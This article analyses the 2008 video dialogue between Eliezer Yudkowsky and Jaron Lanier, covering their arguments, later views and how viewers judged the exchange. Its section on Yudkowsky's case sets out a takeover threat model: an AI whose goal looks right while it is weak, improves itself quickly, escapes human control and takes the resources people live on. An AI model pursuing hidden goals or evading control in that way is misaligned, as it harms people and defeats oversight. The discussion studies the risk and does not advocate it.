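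His other example was the IQ score. As viewers reported it, he objected that three digits suggest more precision than the test has. One of them answered that rounding the score would only add more error, which is easy to check. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. Assume a reliability of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. The typical error of a score is then

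15 × √(1 − 0.95) ≈ 3.35 points

Rounding to the nearest ten adds an error of anything up to 5 points in either direction, with a standard deviation of 10/√12, or about 2.89. Together they give

√(3.35² + 2.89²) ≈ 4.4 points

Rounding therefore makes the error about a third larger. It can also turn a two-point gap between scores of 104 and 106 into a ten-point gap between 100 and 110. Lanier may still be right that readers trust exact scores too much. A tester who shares his worry could report the 104 with its likely range, 97 to 111.

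### Yudkowsky's case for danger

Around 49:09, according to *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, Yudkowsky put preventing human extinction ahead of all the good that AI might do. His reasons are in a chapter he published the same year, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People share emotions and motives because they share an evolutionary history. An AI need not have any of them, so nobody can predict what it will do by imagining being in its place.
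2. Humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence. A mind that was much better at planning and inventing could gain similar power over humans, even if it began with little more than an internet connection.
3. An AI may be able to improve its own design, so it could go from harmless to very powerful quickly.
4. Its programmers may give it a goal that differs from the one they intended, and notice nothing wrong while it is weak.
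5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. An AI could therefore kill people without any hatred, by taking the resources they live on.
6. Researchers need to know how to make an AI safe before anyone builds a powerful one, because they may not get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky illustrated the speed of improvement with an example from nuclear physics. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions, so the reaction grew, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died out. This average is the same *k* that he later discussed with Horgan, and the example shows why researchers might get little warning as *k* passes 1.

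To illustrate the mistaken goal, he told a story about army researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on their photographs but failed on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the scenes without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but programs do make this kind of mistake. He then imagined an AI that learned to value human happiness from pictures of smiles. It might please people while it was weak, but once it was powerful it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

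The argument depends mostly on the steps about rapid improvement and the mistaken goal. Nobody knew the value of *k* in 2008. Current AI models follow most instructions well, but this is only weak evidence that programmers can convey what they want, because Yudkowsky was worried about goals that look right until the system becomes powerful. No step involves consciousness, so the danger would have been the same even if Lanier had been right about everything in the first half hour.

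### Who is responsible for an autonomous machine?

Lanier's main objection was moral. He had written in 2000 that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," a line Edge was still quoting in November 2008. He also called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy," because people who expect machines to take over will stop trying to control them.

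Lanier seems to treat autonomy and responsibility as the same thing. A machine is autonomous, in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, if it does things that nobody chose and nobody can stop in time. Responsibility is about who has to answer for the result. When a dam bursts, the engineers are responsible for the flood although they can't steer the water. Similarly, if an AI escaped human control, its builders would be to blame, but that wouldn't make the rest of humanity any safer. Yudkowsky could agree with this, since he addressed his argument to people who might build such a machine.

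In 2023 Lanier gave an example that fits both views. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-correction feature that sometimes counteracted the pilots, and two of the planes crashed. Lanier blamed how Boeing had handled sales, training and documentation, and he was right to hold the company responsible. But the feature, which had no mind, also counteracted the pilots faster than they could understand what it was doing.

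Lanier and Yudkowsky do disagree about the self-fulfilling prophecy. Lanier expects talk of autonomous machines to make people careless, while Yudkowsky thinks the careless people are those who assume a machine will remain a tool. Both kinds of carelessness are possible, and neither man had data on which is more common.

### Where the two men stand now

Lanier no longer seems to think AI can't work. In 2000 he had called the whole enterprise "an intellectual mistake". Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* that sceptics can always point to whatever computers haven't done yet, because people stop calling a thing AI once it works. The title of Lanier's 2023 essay seems to prove Kurzweil right, but in the essay Lanier called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, "a significant achievement". He objected to describing it as a new mind and preferred to see it as a collaboration among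 the people who had written its training text, something like a version of Wikipedia mashed together using statistics.

Lanier has kept this view since. In The Creative Process' 2025 podcast *AI · Virtual Reality & Dawn of the New Everything*, he praised AI that finds new proteins for medicine and complained about people who treat their own technology as "a new God". At a lecture in April 2026, he mocked the idea of a "super alien angel" that will save or kill everyone, but said of the tool itself, "I'm kind of down with it", according to Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026). He told the StarTalk podcast that young men who earn a lot and think they are the centre of the universe will naturally think they are making God. He admitted he had been much the same at 20, according to Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*.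 By November he was warning that chatbot companies might repeat the mistakes of social media and make addictive products, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026).

Lanier is less consistent about the danger. In The New Yorker he accepted that AI could lead to human extinction "however we think about it". But an essay setting out the same ideas, USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, allows for great harm "only if we insist on mystifying AI". It also describes the two ways of thinking about AI, as a collaboration or as a new entity, as technically equivalent. If they are, people can choose whichever is more useful, but the machine's behavior, including whether it would seize a power station, is the same under both.

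Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic since 2008, when he hoped researchers would work out how to make superhuman AI safe. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of his institute, states its thesis in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Soares limit their claim to AI built with anything like current methods and understanding, so New Statesman (2025) went too far in describing him as rejecting the possibility that anyone could ever align AI, meaning make it pursue what humans want. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor the chips that AI runs on. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that such drastic proposals depend on a very specific set of beliefs about how AI will develop. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that building superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but finds that the book proves "a fair bit less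 than what it states".

One of their main reasons is that engineers grow modern AI by training it on data rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody fully understands it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that the parts that set goals and make plans are conventional software that people can read. That argument is weaker now because companies train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks. Surprisingly, Lanier agrees with Yudkowsky on this point. He wrote in 2023 that a large model contains no definite representation of what it "wants", only "a giant ocean of jello".

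They disagree about what to do about it. Lanier found the 2023 petition for a pause in AI development too vague because nobody had said what would end the pause. He proposed a scheme he calls data dignity, in which companies would trace each output to the people whose work contributed most, credit them and perhaps pay them. Users could then learn, for example, that a nasty chatbot had drawn on a particular soap opera. This would help less with behaviour that a model picks up through trial and error during training, because there may be no source work to trace it to.

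### What the results of 2026 change

Lanier told The Guardian in 2023 that the idea of AI surpassing human ability is "silly because it's made of human abilities", as Futurism reported. He said that a car goes faster than a runner, but nobody thinks the car has become a better runner.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes close to measuring AI purely by its results. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The model still falls short on most of the projects, but a client who receives good work doesn't much care whether the machine that did it is really intelligent. Yudkowsky's argument also requires only that the machine get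 results.

Mathematics is a clearer test, because Lanier has long suspected that machines seem intelligent when people lower their standards, and a proof-checking program applies the same rules to every proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This settled half of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof refutes the claim that AI is "made of human abilities" if that means AI can only rearrange answers people have already found. The claim is true if it means that AI depends on earlier human work, but so does every human mathematician, and this dependence sets no limit on what AI can do.

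These results also count against both men's doubt that faster hardware would bring better software. Much of the progress since 2008 has come from training larger models with more computing power.

They do not affect Lanier's view of consciousness or his point about responsibility. In a January 2026 debate with the AI developer Ben Goertzel, he said that society "cannot function if no one is accountable for AI" (Salmon, 2026, *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*). More capable machines make accountability more pressing. The Yang–Mills proof also supports his view on giving people credit. At Brown he had said that scientists cite one another because "we don't erase each other". The five outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof in November, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

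## How viewers judged the exchange

Yudkowsky was not very happy with the conversation. When he posted the link on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that it was "more of me interviewing Lanier than a dialog" and that he had been "a little too reluctant to interrupt". He thought viewers would at least see the questions he uses to probe other people's beliefs. Lanier does not seem to have published any reaction.

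Because Yudkowsky mostly asked questions, he had few claims to defend, and viewers were mainly judging Lanier.

### The comments on Overcoming Bias

Several dozen comments followed, and most of the people who took a side took Yudkowsky's. By a rough count, about twenty criticised Lanier or praised Yudkowsky, two said that Yudkowsky had lost, and about five defended Lanier in part or tried to explain him sympathetically. (The count is rough because some people posted several times and others were hard to place.)

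The critics mostly complained that Lanier laughed at questions, cited his own experience instead of giving reasons, and changed his claim when Yudkowsky pressed him. Several admired Yudkowsky's patience, though he regretted it.

Two of the critics had not started out on Yudkowsky's side, so their opinions are better evidence than praise from regular readers. One came over from Bloggingheads expecting to sympathise with Lanier, but found his reasoning circular and his appeals to his own expertise "really obnoxious". The other had always found AI and Singularity people off-putting, but became more sympathetic to them because Lanier defended his position so badly.

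One viewer's complaint, unrelated to AI, was that Lanier blamed the 2008 financial crisis largely on people who had trusted oversimplified models of the economy, yet was sure that smart people should vote for Barack Obama. The viewer believed Obama wanted more central control of the economy. These positions are hardly inconsistent, since a voter has to choose somebody and can do so without a precise model of the economy.

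One of the two viewers who thought Yudkowsky had lost told him that his tools came from too narrow a field to match Lanier's breadth, and that his remark about not interrupting was a way of avoiding the truth. The other said Yudkowsky lacked the mathematics and science to challenge Lanier. Neither named an argument of Lanier's that Yudkowsky had failed to answer. The two men spent much of their time on philosophy, so the point about mathematics seems less relevant than it might be if the question were whether Yudkowsky could build an AI.

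Alexander, commenting as Yvain, was disappointed in both men. He had kept waiting for Yudkowsky to say something that would refute Lanier's whole position. He reported Lanier as saying that it makes no difference whether a computer can be intelligent, which is obviously wrong in the usual sense of "intelligent". If Lanier meant "conscious", Alexander thought he was probably right, because little of practical value yet depended on whether computers could be conscious.

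### Why Lanier laughed

A commenter called frelkins gave the fullest defence of Lanier, having met him more than a decade earlier and admitting that liking him might bias the assessment. According to frelkins, Lanier saw early on that he and Yudkowsky had different premises about humanism and about what people can know. Lanier had been through the argument many times, so he laughed out of "frustrated politesse" and urged Yudkowsky to be a better scientist.

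Two other commenters gave good replies. One asked why Lanier had agreed to talk to a research fellow of the Singularity Institute if he didn't want to discuss AI. Another pointed out that two people who can understand each other at all must share some premises, so Lanier and Yudkowsky could have looked for theirs and reasoned from them to the point where they disagreed.

A commenter called Lake compared Lanier to Richard Rorty, the American pragmatist philosopher, who was suspicious of grand theories and preferred changing the subject to refuting them. Lake thought Lanier was hinting that big visions of AI are silly and that a civilised person should find them so. But nobody can correct such a person if their sense of what is silly is wrong. Lake added that if big visions really are too vague to debate, the sensible course is to stay away from such debates, "as opposed to turning up and chuckling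 through them".

Frelkins didn't accept that Lanier found the discussion silly, and replied by listing points on which Lanier clearly differed from Yudkowsky, including what an AI would be. But Lake had complained that Lanier gave too few reasons, and a list of his positions doesn't answer that. Lanier's defenders and critics largely agreed about what he did on camera but disagreed about whether he had an excuse.

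Frelkins also asked why nobody had changed their mind, neither the two speakers nor the people watching. This was a reference to a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976, and which readers of the blog often discussed. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and later learn different things. Their current estimates of some claim *A* are *p* and *q*, and these estimates are common knowledge: each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Then *p* = *q*. The proof is short:

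1. Let *C* be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them.
2. *C* divides into the cases that the first person can tell apart. That person's estimate is *p* in every one of them, so the average over all of *C* is also *p*, and *P*(*A*|*C*) = *p*.
3. *C* also divides into the cases that the second person can tell apart, and the same reasoning gives *P*(*A*|*C*) = *q*.
4. So *p* = *q*.

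Frelkins thought that honest truth-seekers would therefore have moved closer to Lanier. But the theorem doesn't favour either person, so Lanier would have had reason to move too. It also applies only when both people estimate the probability of the same claim. Lanier had called the idea of explaining consciousness absurd, but he gave no probability for it in the transcribed minutes, so there weren't two estimates to bring into agreement.

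### A friendly audience

Readers of Yudkowsky's own blog are a poor sample of viewers. Twenty commenters there sided with him and two with Lanier, but evenly divided viewers would have produced the same ratio if his supporters were ten times as likely to comment. That is easy to believe because he was posting on the blog almost every day.

The readers also had a head start in understanding him. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later video dialogues, with Robert Wright, explained the effect in terms of "inferential distance", roughly how much a listener would have to learn before a speaker's claims made sense. Let *d*(*J*, *A*) be the distance between a judge *J* and a speaker *A*. The commenter's guess was that

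*P*(*J* favours *A* over *B*) > ½ whenever *d*(*J*, *A*) < *d*(*J*, *B*)

because the judge already understands more of what *A* says and is liable to mistake unfamiliar ideas for bad ones. As a crude measure of distance, the commenter suggested counting how many of the speaker's words the judge has read. Regular readers in November 2008 had read months of Yudkowsky's posts and perhaps one essay by Lanier.

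One viewer said that as the conversation went on, Yudkowsky's old posts "kind of clicked into place" as answers to almost every claim Lanier made. The viewer could have had this experience whether Yudkowsky's answers were correct or merely familiar.

In 2009, Yudkowsky asked his readers in *With whom shall I diavlog?* to suggest partners for future diavlogs, the site's word for video dialogues. A commenter called derekz said he had not come across well in earlier ones because he tended to ignore the substance of what his partner said and often seemed pompous. Another, loqi, replied that the format was partly to blame. If your partner says something incoherent, you have to ask what it means, and if the explanation is no better, you have used up time without making progress. Readers there also thought little of Lanier as an opponent. One suggested that the philosopher John Searle, a well-known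 critic of strong AI, could do better than Lanier and the astrophysicist Adam Frank together, and another replied that this wasn't saying much.

As with the Lanier dialogue, a viewer observed that Yudkowsky acted as an interviewer in his later conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which covered the Singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Another viewer commented under Aaronson's blog post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that Yudkowsky seemed very confident about things nobody has ever seen, "be it strong AI or other worlds". This resembles Lanier's complaint about religion.

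### Viewers elsewhere

Written reactions from outside Yudkowsky's circle are scarce. One blogger linked to the video on 2 November 2008 in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence*, a post that received no comments. The blogger thought everyone should watch the video, including people with no interest in technology or philosophy, and praised Yudkowsky's thoughts on what AI would mean but did not mention Lanier's arguments. The blogger already believed that machines would match human intelligence, "whether it takes 20 years or 200".

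Reetz watched more critically in March 2009. He compared the two men to a Southern Baptist minister and a Catholic priest, each convinced that he was the more atheistic and objective. Lanier was a very bright priest "who can't stop doing science in the basement", and Yudkowsky a scientist who couldn't help wanting to build a God. Reetz thought Lanier was by far the more religious of the two, because he treated consciousness as something unique and magical, and he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had missed this or was too polite to mention it. (Yudkowsky had in fact told Lanier that one of his statements sounded religious.)

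Reetz was not a follower of Yudkowsky. On the same blog, he called Friendly AI, the project of making superhuman AI safe for people, "absurdly complex" and "practically intractable", and he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to keep humans happy for its own good. His verdict is therefore more useful than another from Overcoming Bias. But he also found the idea of a non-physical intelligence "embarrassingly romantic", so Lanier was unlikely to persuade him about consciousness.

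A 2011 interview suggests that Lanier's case may come across better in writing than in conversation. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov, who runs a website about the Singularity, disagreed with Lanier that the Singularity is a religion but admired the arguments about software in Lanier's book *You Are Not a Gadget*. After interviewing him, Danaylov wrote in *The Singularity Is A Religion for Geeks* that Lanier's reasoning had seemed less sound in conversation than in the book, and wondered whether his own questions were to blame.

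### Weyl, Alexander and a test for totalists

The longest later discussion is *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, the 2021 LessWrong essay that preserves the excerpt. It compares the 2008 conversation with a dispute between Alexander and Glen Weyl, an economist who has written several articles with Lanier. Weyl had attacked technocracy, or rule by experts, and wanted people to design institutions "in a democratic spirit". Alexander agreed that simple designs and public consultation are good, but thought Weyl was using them to attack rigorous thinking. Alexander, a psychiatrist, said he trusts patients almost completely about how they feel but much less about the cause.

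The essayist presents Weyl as Lanier's protégé and Alexander as Yudkowsky's, but doesn't mention that in 2008 Alexander wrote the best defence of Lanier's argument about consciousness.

The people whom Lanier and Weyl admired match more closely. Asked to explain the difference between humane designers and technocrats, Weyl listed names. Three of them, Douglas Engelbart, Alan Kay and Terry Winograd, were also on the list of humanists in Lanier's 2010 book. Engelbart wanted computers to augment human intellect. When Alexander pressed him, Weyl agreed that it would be good to define that difference more precisely, but asked whether people had to ignore it until then.

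The essayist tried to supply a definition, with a four-point test for Lanier's "cybernetic totalists". A person gets one point for each of the following:

- believing in the Singularity "or something like it"
- unchecked "campus imperialism", Lanier's phrase for experts in one field who think it contains or outranks all the others
- spending at least half their time on autonomous machines, including AI

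They lose a point for spending at least half their time on extending human intellect. A total of 2 or more makes someone a totalist. The essayist scored both men twice, once leniently and once harshly:

| | Singularity | Campus imperialism | Works on AI | Extends intellect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Alexander, harsh | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, lenient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
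| Yudkowsky, harsh | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Kurzweil scored 3. Yudkowsky therefore barely passes, and at least one of his scores is doubtful. The essayist gave him 0 for the Singularity partly because of his 2016 interview with Horgan, but the self-improving AI he described there surely resembles the Singularity. Adding that point raises his harsh total to 2 and makes him a totalist.

The point Yudkowsky loses is also questionable. The essayist deducted it because the community around Yudkowsky tries to teach people to think better, but nobody can spend more than half their time on AI and more than half on extending human intellect unless some of the same work counts as both. Without the deduction, Yudkowsky's harsh total would be 2, even with no points for the Singularity. The essayist admitted that the test wasn't science, and the result depends heavily on who is scoring.

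A commenter went further and argued that no firm criterion separates a bicycle for the mind from a replacement for it. The commenter asked why one of Weyl's complicated economic mechanisms should count as a bicycle if an AI assistant attached to somebody's brain does not. The distinction is hard to draw even for ordinary tools. Satellite navigation, for example, helps drivers find their way and also replaces their sense of direction. Still, a distinction can have clear cases without a precise boundary, as the one between day and night does. The objection is a bigger problem for the test, because a scorer who can't tell which kind of work somebody is doing can't tell whether to add or subtract a point.

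Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had helped create websites where people discuss and vote on ideas, which Engelbart might well have recognised as tools for thinking. The essayist agreed that this software should have counted. The essayist also thought Lanier and Weyl were right to be angry about the business models of Facebook and Twitter, but wrong to aim that anger at Yudkowsky, Alexander and people working on AI safety.

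### Press coverage and later mentions

No newspaper or magazine seems to have reviewed the conversation. The news item in Edge that weekend quoted only Lanier's essay from 2000. No one seems to have returned to the conversation in 2025 or 2026, when AI was constantly in the news and both men were giving interviews about it.
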